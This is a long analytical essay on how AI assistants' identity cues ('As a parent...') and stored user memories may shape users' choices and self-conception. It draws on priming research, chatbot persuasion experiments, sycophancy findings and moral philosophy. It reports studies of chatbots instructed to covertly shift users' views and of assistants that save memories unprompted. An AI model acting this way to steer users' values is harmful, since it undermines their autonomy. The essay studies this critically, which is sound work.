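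Another of the critique's objections is that 84 percent of the effects came from primes that people could see, so the average is weak evidence about influence outside awareness. That matters less for a cue such as "As a parent", which the user can read. But people who can see a cue can also guess its purpose. Only 38 percent of the effects came from studies in which researchers asked participants step by step what they had suspected, so demand effects could account for part of the 0.37.

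Dai and colleagues may be right that some primes work. If so, their average would combine real effects with exaggerated and false ones, and nobody could use it to predict the effect of a particular cue. That prediction would require a large test of the cue itself, like the one eventually done for "be a voter".

### Experiments on environmental identity

*Causal Role of Environmental Identity* is a meta-analysis of experiments that manipulated people's sense of being environmentally minded and then measured their behaviour, intentions or attitudes. It is more relevant to identity cues than a review of primes about money or old age, because the experiments tried to change how people see themselves. Across 120 effects and 15,228 people, the average $d$ was 0.12. In the job example, an effect of that size would shorten the longest week people would accept by a little over an hour.

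The most common technique was to have people recall their own past behaviour, much as Chaiken and Baldwin's questionnaire had done. Its average effect, 0.07, was not significant. The paper's conclusion is that the evidence for a causal effect is "very weak and partly or completely spurious".

In the meta-analysis, the type of outcome made no significant difference to the effect. This gives no support to the idea that a cue changes stated intentions more than behaviour because stating an intention takes less effort. However, an average effect of only 0.12 leaves little room for a difference, and 120 effects divided among three types of outcome may be too few to detect one. The result also does not mean that intentions reliably predict behaviour. In the 2014 primaries, the noun made survey answers more positive without raising turnout.

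The meta-analysis found a moderate to strong association between environmental identity and environmentally friendly behaviour. Two explanations could reconcile this with the weak experimental effects. Identity may not cause the behaviour, for example if people conclude that they are environmentalists because they already recycle. Or identity may matter a great deal, but the experiments barely changed it. The second explanation is plausible because the manipulations had only a small effect on measures of identity.

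Psychologists testing whether identity guides behaviour can therefore reasonably ask for stronger manipulations, but that defence is less useful for judging what a cue does. If spending a few minutes recalling their own recycling hardly changes how environmentally minded people feel, a passing phrase in a question may not change it much either. In *Environmentální identita*, the announcement of a lecture in Prague, Urban (2026) concludes from a meta-analysis and several experiments that campaigns that try to change people's environmental identity are probably not a useful way to protect nature.

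Survey questions about identity seem to have little effect either. *Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior* reports that, in an experiment with 951 people, asking first about topics such as environmentalist identity changed people's later reports of their behaviour by a $d$ of at most 0.12. Measuring identification before giving a cue, which Benjamin and colleagues could not do, therefore need not spoil an experiment, even if it reminds people of the identity.

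### Book clubs and pronouns

Some researchers cue a way of thinking about oneself instead of a particular group or role. People with an independent self-construal see themselves mainly as separate individuals, while people with an interdependent one see themselves mainly through their ties to others. In a study in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, researchers cued one or the other in 250 people and asked them to imagine choosing seven books for a book club whose members were split between fiction and nonfiction. People given the independent cue followed their own taste more when the club had ten members than when it had four. Club size made little difference to people given the interdependent cue.

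In *Data Replicada #2*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) describe two attempts to repeat this. As in the original, the cue was counting the pronouns in a paragraph, which were either all singular, such as "I", or all plural, such as "we".

In the first attempt, with 1,118 people, the predicted pattern was significant (p = .022). But because of a typing error, one of the options offered eight books instead of seven, all of them fiction. The researchers had also added a second wave of participants after the first was inconclusive, and correcting for this raises the p-value to .047. They fixed the option and repeated the experiment with 1,305 people. The pattern was in the same direction but far from significant (p = .432).

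The estimates were 0.162 and 0.050, with standard errors of 0.070 and 0.064. The gap between them could easily be due to chance, so they don't amount to one success and one failure that cancel out. Both are consistent with a small effect, and the second is also consistent with none. If the first estimate is right, the original study had a 22.4 percent chance of detecting the effect, and a study would need 1,650 people to have an 80 percent chance. If the second is right, the original study had a 7.8 percent chance, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false positive, and a study would need 16,500 people to have an 80 percent chance.

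The details did not fit the theory well either. In the corrected version, both groups with the interdependent cue chose more selfishly than the group with the independent cue and a large club, which should have been the most selfish. The original researchers replied that they still believe in the effect, though its size is unclear. They suggested that running the second replication just before Christmas might have weakened it. People may well think more about others in December, but if the season can override the cue, the cue has little influence on people's choices.

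### Faint cues and open statements

Most of the cues in the priming reviews, such as counting pronouns, came up in passing and had no stated connection to the choice. An assistant that asks "As someone who puts family first, would you take the job?" is directly linking a fact about the user to the decision, and it can repeat the cue every week.

Openly reminding people of their attitudes can affect a choice with something at stake. Flörchinger, Frondel and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-environmental behavior and environmentalist movements*, reminded some participants in a large survey of their attitude towards the climate movement Fridays for Future. Participants chose between a flight voucher and a train voucher. Those who got the reminder were more likely to choose the train voucher, and the effect was largest among people who disliked the movement.

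Activation alone would not predict this result, because reminding people that they oppose a climate movement should not make them travel the way the movement recommends. The researchers suggest moral balancing, in which people make up for an attitude that reflects badly on them. Participants may instead have wanted to look good to the researchers. Similarly, if an assistant describes a user as putting pay ahead of family, the user might refuse the job to prove the description wrong.

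Repeating a remark could strengthen its effect, or it could tire the user and make them more likely to object. The reviews of priming do little to settle which. In the experiment on schoolchildren's tidiness, the adults repeated their remark for several days, but no class heard it only once, so the results can't show whether repetition made a difference.

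## Identity cues in conversations with AI assistants

An assistant can repeat a cue every week because it keeps a description of the user. When it asks "As someone who puts family first, would you take the job?", it picks out one part of that description. The user's reply may then become part of the description and affect how the assistant words a later question. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately. But no published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether an assistant opens with "As a parent", "As someone who values health" or no identity, and then measured what people choose. The evidence on how these cues affect users comes from studies of related questions.

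### Where the description comes from

Users supply some identity cues themselves. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who set up chatbots to comfort them and often specified their own identity as well as the chatbot's. Some were role-playing, and some picked an avatar to match their mood. An assistant that saved these details as lasting facts could mistake a temporary role or mood for a permanent trait. The business that runs an assistant can also supply identity cues. For example, an engineering firm might instruct the assistant it gives its staff to treat every user as an engineer.

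The other identity cues come from memory, a feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In documentation quoted in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI explains that ChatGPT saves details when users ask it to, and may also save useful ones "without you needing to ask". Users can review, change and delete what it has saved. OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks.

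Dash and colleagues found 2,050 saved memories in ChatGPT data donated by 80 regular users in the United States and Europe, who had requested it under European privacy law. Users had asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4 percent. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests such as "keep in mind that I have two children". Even so, ChatGPT saved most of the memories without being asked.

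Of the memories, 52 percent described something psychological, and nearly three quarters of those recorded a desire, such as wanting to make meaningful changes in one's life. Despite OpenAI's policy, 35 percent of the users had health information in memory. An assistant with a note that a user asked about blood pressure could easily begin a question with "As someone who values health", although the note is weak evidence of how much the user would give up for their health.

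Some of the memories ChatGPT saved went beyond what the user had said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and it saved that the user wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Both guesses are reasonable, but the person who asked about Nirvana may have been buying a present for someone else.

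### Which part the assistant mentions

A long-term user may have hundreds of saved memories, and an assistant can't mention them all. In the experiments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the model received the 20 memories most similar to the user's question. One version of its instructions told it to use a memory only where it was clearly relevant, though it could still adapt its framing and examples to the user. A more aggressive version told it to always look for connections and to tailor "examples, emphasis, and framing" to the user's profile, even when the question was factual.

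These are research prompts, and companies may use different ones. But any system that selects memories by similarity will tend to bring up whichever identity the question's wording suggests. The same user could ask about the same new job in two ways. If the user writes "The new job is ten hours more a week, is that too much?", the closest memories will probably be about time, such as a note about leaving work early to collect the children. If the user writes "The new job is on a team that builds compilers, should I go?", the closest memories will probably be about programming.

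Sometimes an assistant makes a choice for the user without asking a question. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes systems that build a profile of a user's traits and then use it to plan tasks on the web. When searching for jobs, such an agent could use the profile to leave out every position with long hours. The user would never see an identity cue they could object to.

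### How a reply becomes a preference

After a conversation, the assistant may revise its description of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gave a model the old memory and the new dialogue and asked it to combine them into an updated account of the user's personality in no more than 20 sentences. A limit like that forces the model to drop details, and the words "As a parent" at the start of a question are easy to drop.

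Dash and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's memories are mostly faithful. They found that 84 percent of memories overlapped directly with what the user had written or with earlier memories, while 47 percent overlapped directly with the message that had triggered them. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones.

Their comparison covered what users had written but not how the assistant had worded its messages. If the assistant asks a question that begins "As a parent" and the user replies "No, my family matters more than the money", the memory "puts family ahead of money" would count as perfectly faithful. To account for identity cues, an accuracy check would need to include the question as well as the answer.

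A small calculation shows how far this process could go. Suppose an assistant has one note about the user as a parent and one about the user as an engineer. Before each question it picks a note at random and words the question to match. The user answers in line with the cue, and the assistant saves the answer as another note of the same kind. The chance that the first two questions both go to the parent is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$, because after one parent answer two of the three notes are about the parent. The chance that both go to the engineer is also a third, which leaves a third for one of each. In general, after $n$ questions every possible split of the new notes has the same probability:

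$$P(k \text{ parent notes out of } n) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After ten questions, the chance that at least eight of the new notes are the same kind is therefore 6 in 11, or 55 percent. If the assistant had ignored its notes and tossed a coin before each question, the chance would be 11 percent. Two users with identical values could easily end up with opposite profiles, and each profile would look like the result of ten consistent answers.

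The calculation gives the worst case, in which the user's reply depends entirely on the cue. In practice, users do not always answer in line with a cue, and assistants do not pick notes at random. If cues have effects as small as the one in the meta-analysis of environmental identity, most answers would be the same whichever identity the assistant named, and the profile would depend mainly on the user.

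### Changes in how users describe themselves

A label lasts only if users start describing themselves differently, and one experiment has measured whether talking with a chatbot leads them to do so. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 Americans rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100 percent, before and after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Half chose from personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest chose from impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had the model fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers.

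People who had talked about personal topics moved towards the model's answers. Li and colleagues measured the distance between a person and the model by adding up the differences on all 20 traits. Dividing their totals by 20 gives the average gap per trait, which shrank from about 21 percentage points to 19. In the group with impersonal topics, it shrank from about 23 to 22, which was not a significant change. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and 72 percent of the personal group said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

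The chatbot rarely told people what they were like. Only 13 of the 1,919 exchanges mentioned any of the 20 traits, so direct labelling cannot account for much of the shift. The researchers think people pick up a partner's traits from its language and start to see themselves in a similar way, as friends do.

A simpler explanation is that talking about their dreams with a friendly listener puts people in a good mood. They would then rate themselves a little higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, which would bring them closer to the model if its ratings were flattering. The experiment can't rule this out because all the participants talked with the same model. Giving some people a gloomy or disorganized chatbot would help test this, because a good mood should not make people rate themselves as gloomier or more disorganized. The difference between the two groups' changes was also only about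 one percentage point per trait, and the researchers measured it right after the conversation.

Interviews suggest larger changes may build up over time. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions described a gradual shift in how they saw themselves. One had become more confident but could not say whether this came from the chatbot's constant affirmation or from working through problems with it. Another said putting feelings into words for the chatbot gave them a clearer sense of their identity. People who enjoy AI companions are a self-selected group, and most people's view of themselves changes over months anyway, so the interviews cannot show that the chatbot caused these changes.

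They do suggest how attribution might happen in an ordinary conversation. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who tells Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work and is told how brave they were. The user may not have thought of it as bravery until then. The remark is a value label applied after an act, like those given to the donors in Kraut's experiment, and the user brought up the act themselves.

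### Cues that are open, personal and repeated

Unlike the cues in most laboratory questionnaires, an assistant's cue is easy to see and may appear again in a later conversation. It also refers to something about the particular user, who can object by replying, "Don't bring my children into this."

An open cue is not necessarily weaker than a hidden one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no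 question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the longest working week that parents would accept has a standard deviation of 10 hours, as in the earlier example, the smaller effect would change it by about 20 minutes and the larger by more than three and a half hours.

The result gives some reason to doubt that small remarks add up over many conversations. But the two chatbots differed in more than openness. The open conversation was about the policy, whereas the secret arguer had to wait for someone to mention it, which may not have happened often. A user with a job offer brings up the job themselves. Both chatbots also gave arguments, while "As a parent" gives none, so neither treatment was an identity cue.

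A much smaller experiment found large and lasting effects from conversations whose purpose people did not know. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral matters. The persuasive chatbot tried to lower first ratings above five and raise those below five.

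Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

A weakness of this design is that extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, even if nobody tries to change them. The researchers chose the direction of persuasion from the first rating, so this drift would have looked like successful persuasion both times. The neutral conversations would not have revealed it, since their average rating started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. Even if the whole effect is real, it came from a chatbot arguing about one specific act, which again is closer to persuasion than to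 an identity cue.

An assistant's cues are also personal, but this may not make them more persuasive. In a study of political persuasion, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that four kinds of AI message all changed people's attitudes, but that tailoring the message to the person, or letting them discuss it with the AI, added little to the effect of a single generic message. Knowing that the user has two children may help an assistant give relevant advice without making its opening phrase any more persuasive.

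A personal cue can also misdescribe the user, which a generic one can't. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) looked at AI systems that help people see a troubling situation in a better light. It reports that users felt affirmed when the AI's suggestions resembled their own outlook, and cites earlier work in which statements that people did not identify with felt eerie or threatened their sense of autonomy. A user who has never thought of themselves as health-minded may therefore reject "As someone who values health" outright. A label that is nearly right is more dangerous, because the user will be comfortable with it and have little reason to correct it.

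None of these experiments varied a value label, which names a value without giving an argument. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested nearly the reverse, a chatbot instructed to argue for lower US military spending on grounds of fiscal conservatism without using that term. Comparing a label with an argument, for the same value and the same decision, would show whether naming the value has any effect by itself.

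### Whether users can tell what influenced them

Users can object to a cue only if they notice its influence, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as most important to them, but it had made no overall difference to their choices, and effort had mattered most.

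Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. People gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 out of 4 and effort 2.18, so they considered the two almost equally important. Predictions based on people's own rankings were right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for predictions based on their past choices and 58.9 percent for predictions that gave all four factors equal weight. So an assistant would have gained nothing by asking people what mattered to them and saving "wants help with urgent emails."

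Asking users whether "As a parent" affected their answer is therefore not a reliable test. A user may sincerely say it made no difference, just as most of the people who talked with GPT-4o about personal topics noticed no change in themselves. A user could also blame the phrase for an answer they would have given anyway.

People's answers vary even without an identity cue. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the ratings people give to AI responses. Companies use these ratings to train models. One large set of ratings included 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In a fifth of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many people had no opinion about such exchanges and made up a number because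 the task required one.

The same could happen if an assistant addressed a user as a parent on Monday and as an engineer on Tuesday when asking about the job. If the user's answer changed, the cause could be the cue or ordinary inconsistency. The assistant could estimate how much of the change was inconsistency by sometimes repeating a question with the same wording. People's answers about a job decision are probably steadier than their ratings of a greeting, though.

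Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The average score shifted by 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one pair. About 13 percent of the people (two of the 15) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported spread implies average shifts of about 10 and 26 points for the two pairs, and a 26-point average is almost impossible if only two people moved by 15 points or more. The survey also did not mention anyone's identity, so it adds very little here.

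### When the cue changes the advice

As well as affecting the user directly, a cue like "As a parent" can change the advice they get, because it is part of the text the model works from. If the assistant has just written those words, its next sentence may well be about the children. A user who then turns down the job may be responding to a one-sided list of reasons, and would have turned it down whether or not they were thinking of themselves as a parent.

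Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested how easily a model's decisions change with wording. They collected about 24,000 two-option dilemmas, including medical, legal and moral ones. For each dilemma, they had a model write a version that kept the facts but stressed values favouring the option the tested model had not chosen, without naming those values. For comparison, they used neutral paraphrases. Some of the dilemmas were conflicts between a person's obligations in different roles, similar to the job question.

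| Model | All dilemmas: value-laden wording | All dilemmas: paraphrase | Role conflicts: value-laden wording | Role conflicts: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 40.2% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 28.0% |

Paraphrasing alone reversed about a fifth of the models' decisions, so their answers to many of the dilemmas were unstable. Beyond the changes from paraphrasing, value-laden wording reversed another 15 to 26 percent of decisions, and role conflicts reversed from 6 percent for Mistral to 27 percent for Qwen.

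The three models are small and date from 2024, but Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and commercial models. The facts may not always have stayed the same, however. In one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably think these are different posts. The models also had to choose one option, while an assistant talking to a user can give the case for both. Simple countermeasures, such as instructions in the prompt, did not make the models more stable and sometimes made them less so. An operator who tells an assistant to ignore the user's identity should check that the instruction works.

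Stored descriptions can affect advice even when the assistant doesn't mention them. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Jain and colleagues found that models often agree with users more when they have a memory profile of them. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same paper describes work by Liu and colleagues in which models asked to write as a person with an unusual mix of traits sometimes fell back on stereotypes. An assistant that knows only that the user is a parent may likewise advise an imaginary typical parent, though this user may have gladly worked longer hours at their last job.

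An experiment could separate an identity cue's effect on the model's advice from its effect on the user's choice. Researchers would generate advice with or without telling the model that the user has children, then show the advice to parents and ask either "As a parent, would you take it?" or "Would you take it?"

| Share who refuse the job | User reads "Would you take it?" | User reads "As a parent, would you take it?" |
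|---|---|---|
| Model does not know about the children | 40% | 46% |
| Model knows about the children | 52% | 58% |

Here the phrase raises refusals by 6 points and the change in advice raises them by 12. Researchers who compared an ordinary assistant with one that knew about the children and opened with "As a parent" would find a difference of 18 points. They would probably attribute all of it to the user's identity, although two thirds came from the change in the model's advice. They might then remedy it by having the assistant drop the phrase, which would leave the 12 points that come from the advice.

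### Proposals for limiting how AI changes preferences

Some researchers think AI systems should follow explicit limits on how they change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing wants to practical goals to identities and values. They also argue that any system people talk to will influence them, so they propose governing the influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

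In their model, $x_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the user's preferences and $b_t$ is the user's beliefs. The system takes an action $a_t$, and presents it in a certain way, $m_t$. The world, the user's beliefs and the user's preferences all change from one step to the next, with probabilities that depend on these five things. For preferences, that means:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, m_t, a_t, b_t, x_t)$$

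In Kanwal and Tran's framework, the system can change people's preferences, which most earlier methods treat as a fixed target outside the system. An identity cue would change them through $m_t$. Kanwal and Tran say designers and institutions set $m_t$, while the AI's training determines $a_t$. That division suits an app with fixed menus better than an assistant that writes its own opening phrases.

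One of their limits concerns conflict between the layers. They give the example of someone who earns money to support a family, but whose work begins to undermine family life. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree in the situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later conflict, the total over a whole course of events $\tau$ must stay below a tolerance:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

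The limit would stop an assistant from exploiting the conflict between the user's ambitions as an engineer and commitments as a parent. But an assistant could also comply with the limit by bringing up the children so consistently that the user gradually lost interest in engineering, which would end the conflict.

Another limit is that users should not regret the result. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, though they mean approval of how things turned out, whereas philosophers usually mean approval of one's own desires. They measure dissatisfaction, $D_{\text{refl}}$, from the standpoint of the user's final preferences, $\theta_T$:

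$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

However, the assistant may have helped to form $\theta_T$. If a year of questions beginning "As someone who puts family first" has made the user such a person, they will approve of having refused the job. An assistant that had spent the year appealing to the user's identity as an engineer could have made them equally pleased to have accepted. Both assistants pass the regret test, so the user's protection would have to come mostly from the limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want.

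Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran build on, judge a system's action by every set of preferences the person might come to have, rather than by the final preferences alone. The action passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to each set. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that has to word a question, since even "Would you take it?" may get the answer of whichever identity the user already has in mind.

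## Whether one self speaks with more authority than the others

Even if the user always answers from whichever identity is in mind, one of the answers could still deserve more weight than the others. A sceptic would deny this with an argument that has four premises:

1. A desire is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection.
2. People always reflect with some identity in mind.
3. Different identities lead people to endorse different options.
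4. No standpoint free of identity can settle which endorsement is right.

The sceptic concludes that no endorsement has more authority than the others. Suppose that one morning at work the user approves of their desire for harder technical problems and wants it to decide the matter. That evening, while reading to the children, the user approves just as sincerely of the desire to be home by six. By the first premise, both desires are the user's own. The user could reconsider the next day, but would then be thinking as an engineer, a parent or something else, so the sceptic sees no way to break the tie.

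Parekh gives the second premise some support in *Reason and Identity*, arguing that identity influences which reasons people find relevant and persuasive. But people may be able to reflect with two identities in mind. For example, the user could ask what an engineer with two young children should do, and the weighted-average model lets both identities count at once.

The third premise holds in the job example only because the example stipulates it. Most cues that researchers have tested on large samples had small effects or none, so many people would probably endorse the same option as parents and as engineers. Some people who say no "as a parent" may also be giving only a partial assessment, before they endorse either option. Still, the sceptic needs only some real conflicts, and these are most likely in close decisions, where people most want help.

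### Wanting to want something

The first premise comes mainly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He defined a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

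Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and so doesn't want the craving to lead to action.

Frankfurt also compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to stop, and wants the desire to stop to be stronger. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which is stronger. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict identifies with the desire to stop and so makes it more truly their own, even though they always give in to the craving.

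Gary Watson objects, in a 1975 essay in the same volume, that second-order desires are only more desires. Including them in a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them authority, and a person could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton addict is to first-order ones. Third- or fourth-order desires raise the same question. Frankfurt had already replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves nothing more to ask. Watson calls this arbitrary, because refusing to ask a further question doesn't show that the commitment has any special relation to the person. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that the idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

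Identity cues make Watson's objection more pressing. At work, the user wants to act on the desire for hard problems, wants to be the kind of person who wants that, and has no doubts at any level. At bedtime, the same is true of the desire to be home. Each commitment is decisive while it lasts, so we can't use decisiveness to determine which one has authority. Going up another level doesn't help either if the user forms the desires at every level while thinking as the same identity.

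This assumes that cues can change which desires people approve of, but the experiments on spending, risk and honesty did not measure that. The closest evidence is that people were less satisfied with a choice when they evaluated it under a different identity, but being satisfied with a film is not the same as approving of the desire to see it.

Watson's own theory relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson takes people's values to be the aims and principles they would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. Some desires make their object seem worthwhile only while they last, and Watson thinks people should be on guard against them. His theory would help a user who wants the job only for an hour after talking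 with a persuasive recruiter, but it doesn't settle whether the engineer's or the parent's answer should count more, since the user can be as calm and honest at work as at home.

Watson calls the whole set of a person's values their standpoint, and argues that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values. This supports part of the fourth premise. But a standpoint in this sense is broader than an identity. The user values both hard problems and evenings at home, and the active identity may affect only which of these values the user attends to. Watson suspects that a person whose values were split badly enough to form two standpoints would have none, but few engineers with children are split that badly.

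Neither theory accounts well for where an endorsement came from. In the introduction to the volume, Watson writes that Frankfurt's account does not explain what is wrong with attitudes produced by brainwashing or indoctrination, and adds in a footnote that the theory of values has the same problem. A milder version of the problem arises when an assistant repeats a value label to a user every week for a year, since the first premise would count any desire the user came to approve of as the user's own.

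### Caring over time

Frankfurt's later work gives a larger role to time. In Frankfurt (2005), *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, people are wholehearted when they are doing what they want, from the motive they want to act on, with no conflict at any higher level. The user may be wholehearted both at the office and at bedtime, so wholeheartedness does not settle which self has more authority. Caring about something requires more than this, because people who care about something also want to keep wanting it. They feel that neglecting it is a lapse, and they try to revive the desire if it fades.

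The user can look for signs that they care about something even when another role has their attention. An engineer who sets an alarm for five o'clock, knowing they could easily lose track of time, cares about evenings at home even while absorbed in work. If the engineer also reads technical papers after the children are asleep to stay interested in the field, they care about their work too. But if the engineer's wish for longer hours disappears whenever they leave the building, and they never miss it, there is less reason to count it as something they care about.

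Frankfurt also rejects the idea that people need a neutral starting point to work out what to care about. Someone who suspended all their convictions could not begin. People first have to ask what they already care about, which Frankfurt says is a question of fact. The sceptic can reply that the user will answer that question differently at home and at work. That may be true of what the user says, but the alarm and the evenings of reading are also evidence of what the user cares about.

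Frankfurt says that what counts is people's present effort to manage themselves, not how they came to be as they are, so the problem of the assistant's weekly label remains. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's emphasis shifted over the years from whether a desire is a person's own to an ideal of psychic health. Wanting the job wholeheartedly may be healthier than agonizing over it, but that doesn't show that the wholehearted answer is right.

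### Keeping to a policy

Michael Bratman gives a different reason for some attitudes to have authority. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the idea that adult humans reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as the same agent throughout a long project. According to the review *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central idea of Bratman's later essays is that people can form policies about their own deliberation. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes such policies as dictating how a person will take competing reasons into account.

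A user might have the policy "When work and family conflict, I count time with the children more heavily." Bratman's answer to Watson is that a policy like this can represent the person's own point of view, rather than being just one more desire, because it connects what they decide today with what they decided last month and will decide next year. On Bratman's view, such connections help make someone a single agent over time.

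In the weighted-average model, the policy would fix the weights before any cue arrives. The norms are again 55 hours for engineers and 30 for parents, with an identity-free baseline of 40. Suppose the user adopts a policy on a Sunday with the children, giving the parent norm a weight of 0.4, the engineer norm 0.2 and the baseline 0.4. The longest acceptable week is then 39 hours, and a user who keeps to the policy will refuse the 43-hour job whether the assistant says "as a parent" or "as an engineer". But if the user had adopted a policy at the office, with the parent and engineer weights swapped, the longest acceptable week would be 44 hours and the user would take the job.

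So a policy can protect the user from later cues, but not from the one that was present when they adopted it. Someone who keeps to Sunday's policy through several months of working days has, however, had many chances to reconsider it as an engineer. If they drop it every Monday, they never really had the policy. Persistence is still imperfect evidence that they endorse it, since people also keep to policies out of habit, or because nothing has made them think about the alternative.

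### Humanity and other practical identities

In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard accepts something close to the sceptic's second premise. She argues that people need a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Most people have a jumble of them, such as being someone's friend, a member of a religion or a psychiatrist. Each brings reasons and obligations, such as a psychiatrist's duty not to reveal what patients say in confidence.

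Korsgaard then argues that a person's other identities all depend on their identity as a human being. People can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and they need some conception of who they are to answer. They have this need because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being an animal that reflects in this way. Someone who acts on their reasons as a parent or an engineer is therefore also treating it as important that human beings live by such identities, and so must value their own humanity. A person who stops being an engineer can still have reasons to act, but nobody can give up their human identity and still have reasons to do anything.

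If the argument works, humanity is a standpoint that the user occupies both at home and at work, so the two selves can both appeal to it when they disagree. But it does little to settle whether to take the job. Valuing humanity would rule out a job that involved cheating people, while it is compatible with either accepting or refusing a 43-hour week of honest engineering. Korsgaard also says in a note that more fundamental identities do not always override less fundamental ones, and offers no account of how to settle conflicts among them.

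Korsgaard says that some identities matter so much to people that acting against them would mean losing themselves. The user could ask, "Could I take this job and still be the kind of parent I value being?" If the job meant three years on an oil rig, the answer might be no whichever identity the user had in mind. If it meant ten extra hours a week, the answer would probably be yes, although those hours may seem much more like desertion when the user considers them at a child's bedtime than at the office.

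G. A. Cohen objected that being a Mafioso can also be a practical identity, yet it gives nobody a reason to commit murder when the boss asks. Korsgaard replied that the wider Kantian theory deals with such cases. In *Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status*, Scanlon (2018) argues instead that an identity gives people reasons only if they have good enough reason to hold it. Someone who tries to choose a career by looking inward to discover "who they are" may be avoiding the question of what is worth doing.

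Scanlon's view helps with the job question because it draws attention to reasons that don't depend on what the user is thinking about. The younger child needs someone to collect them at six whether or not the user has the children in mind. The team counting on the user to finish a project has a claim on the user even on a Sunday. If the user answers as an engineer and overlooks the child's need, or answers as a parent and overlooks the team's claim, the answer is flawed. The user can recognize the flaw when someone points it out, without first setting aside every identity.

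### Choosing an identity or discovering one

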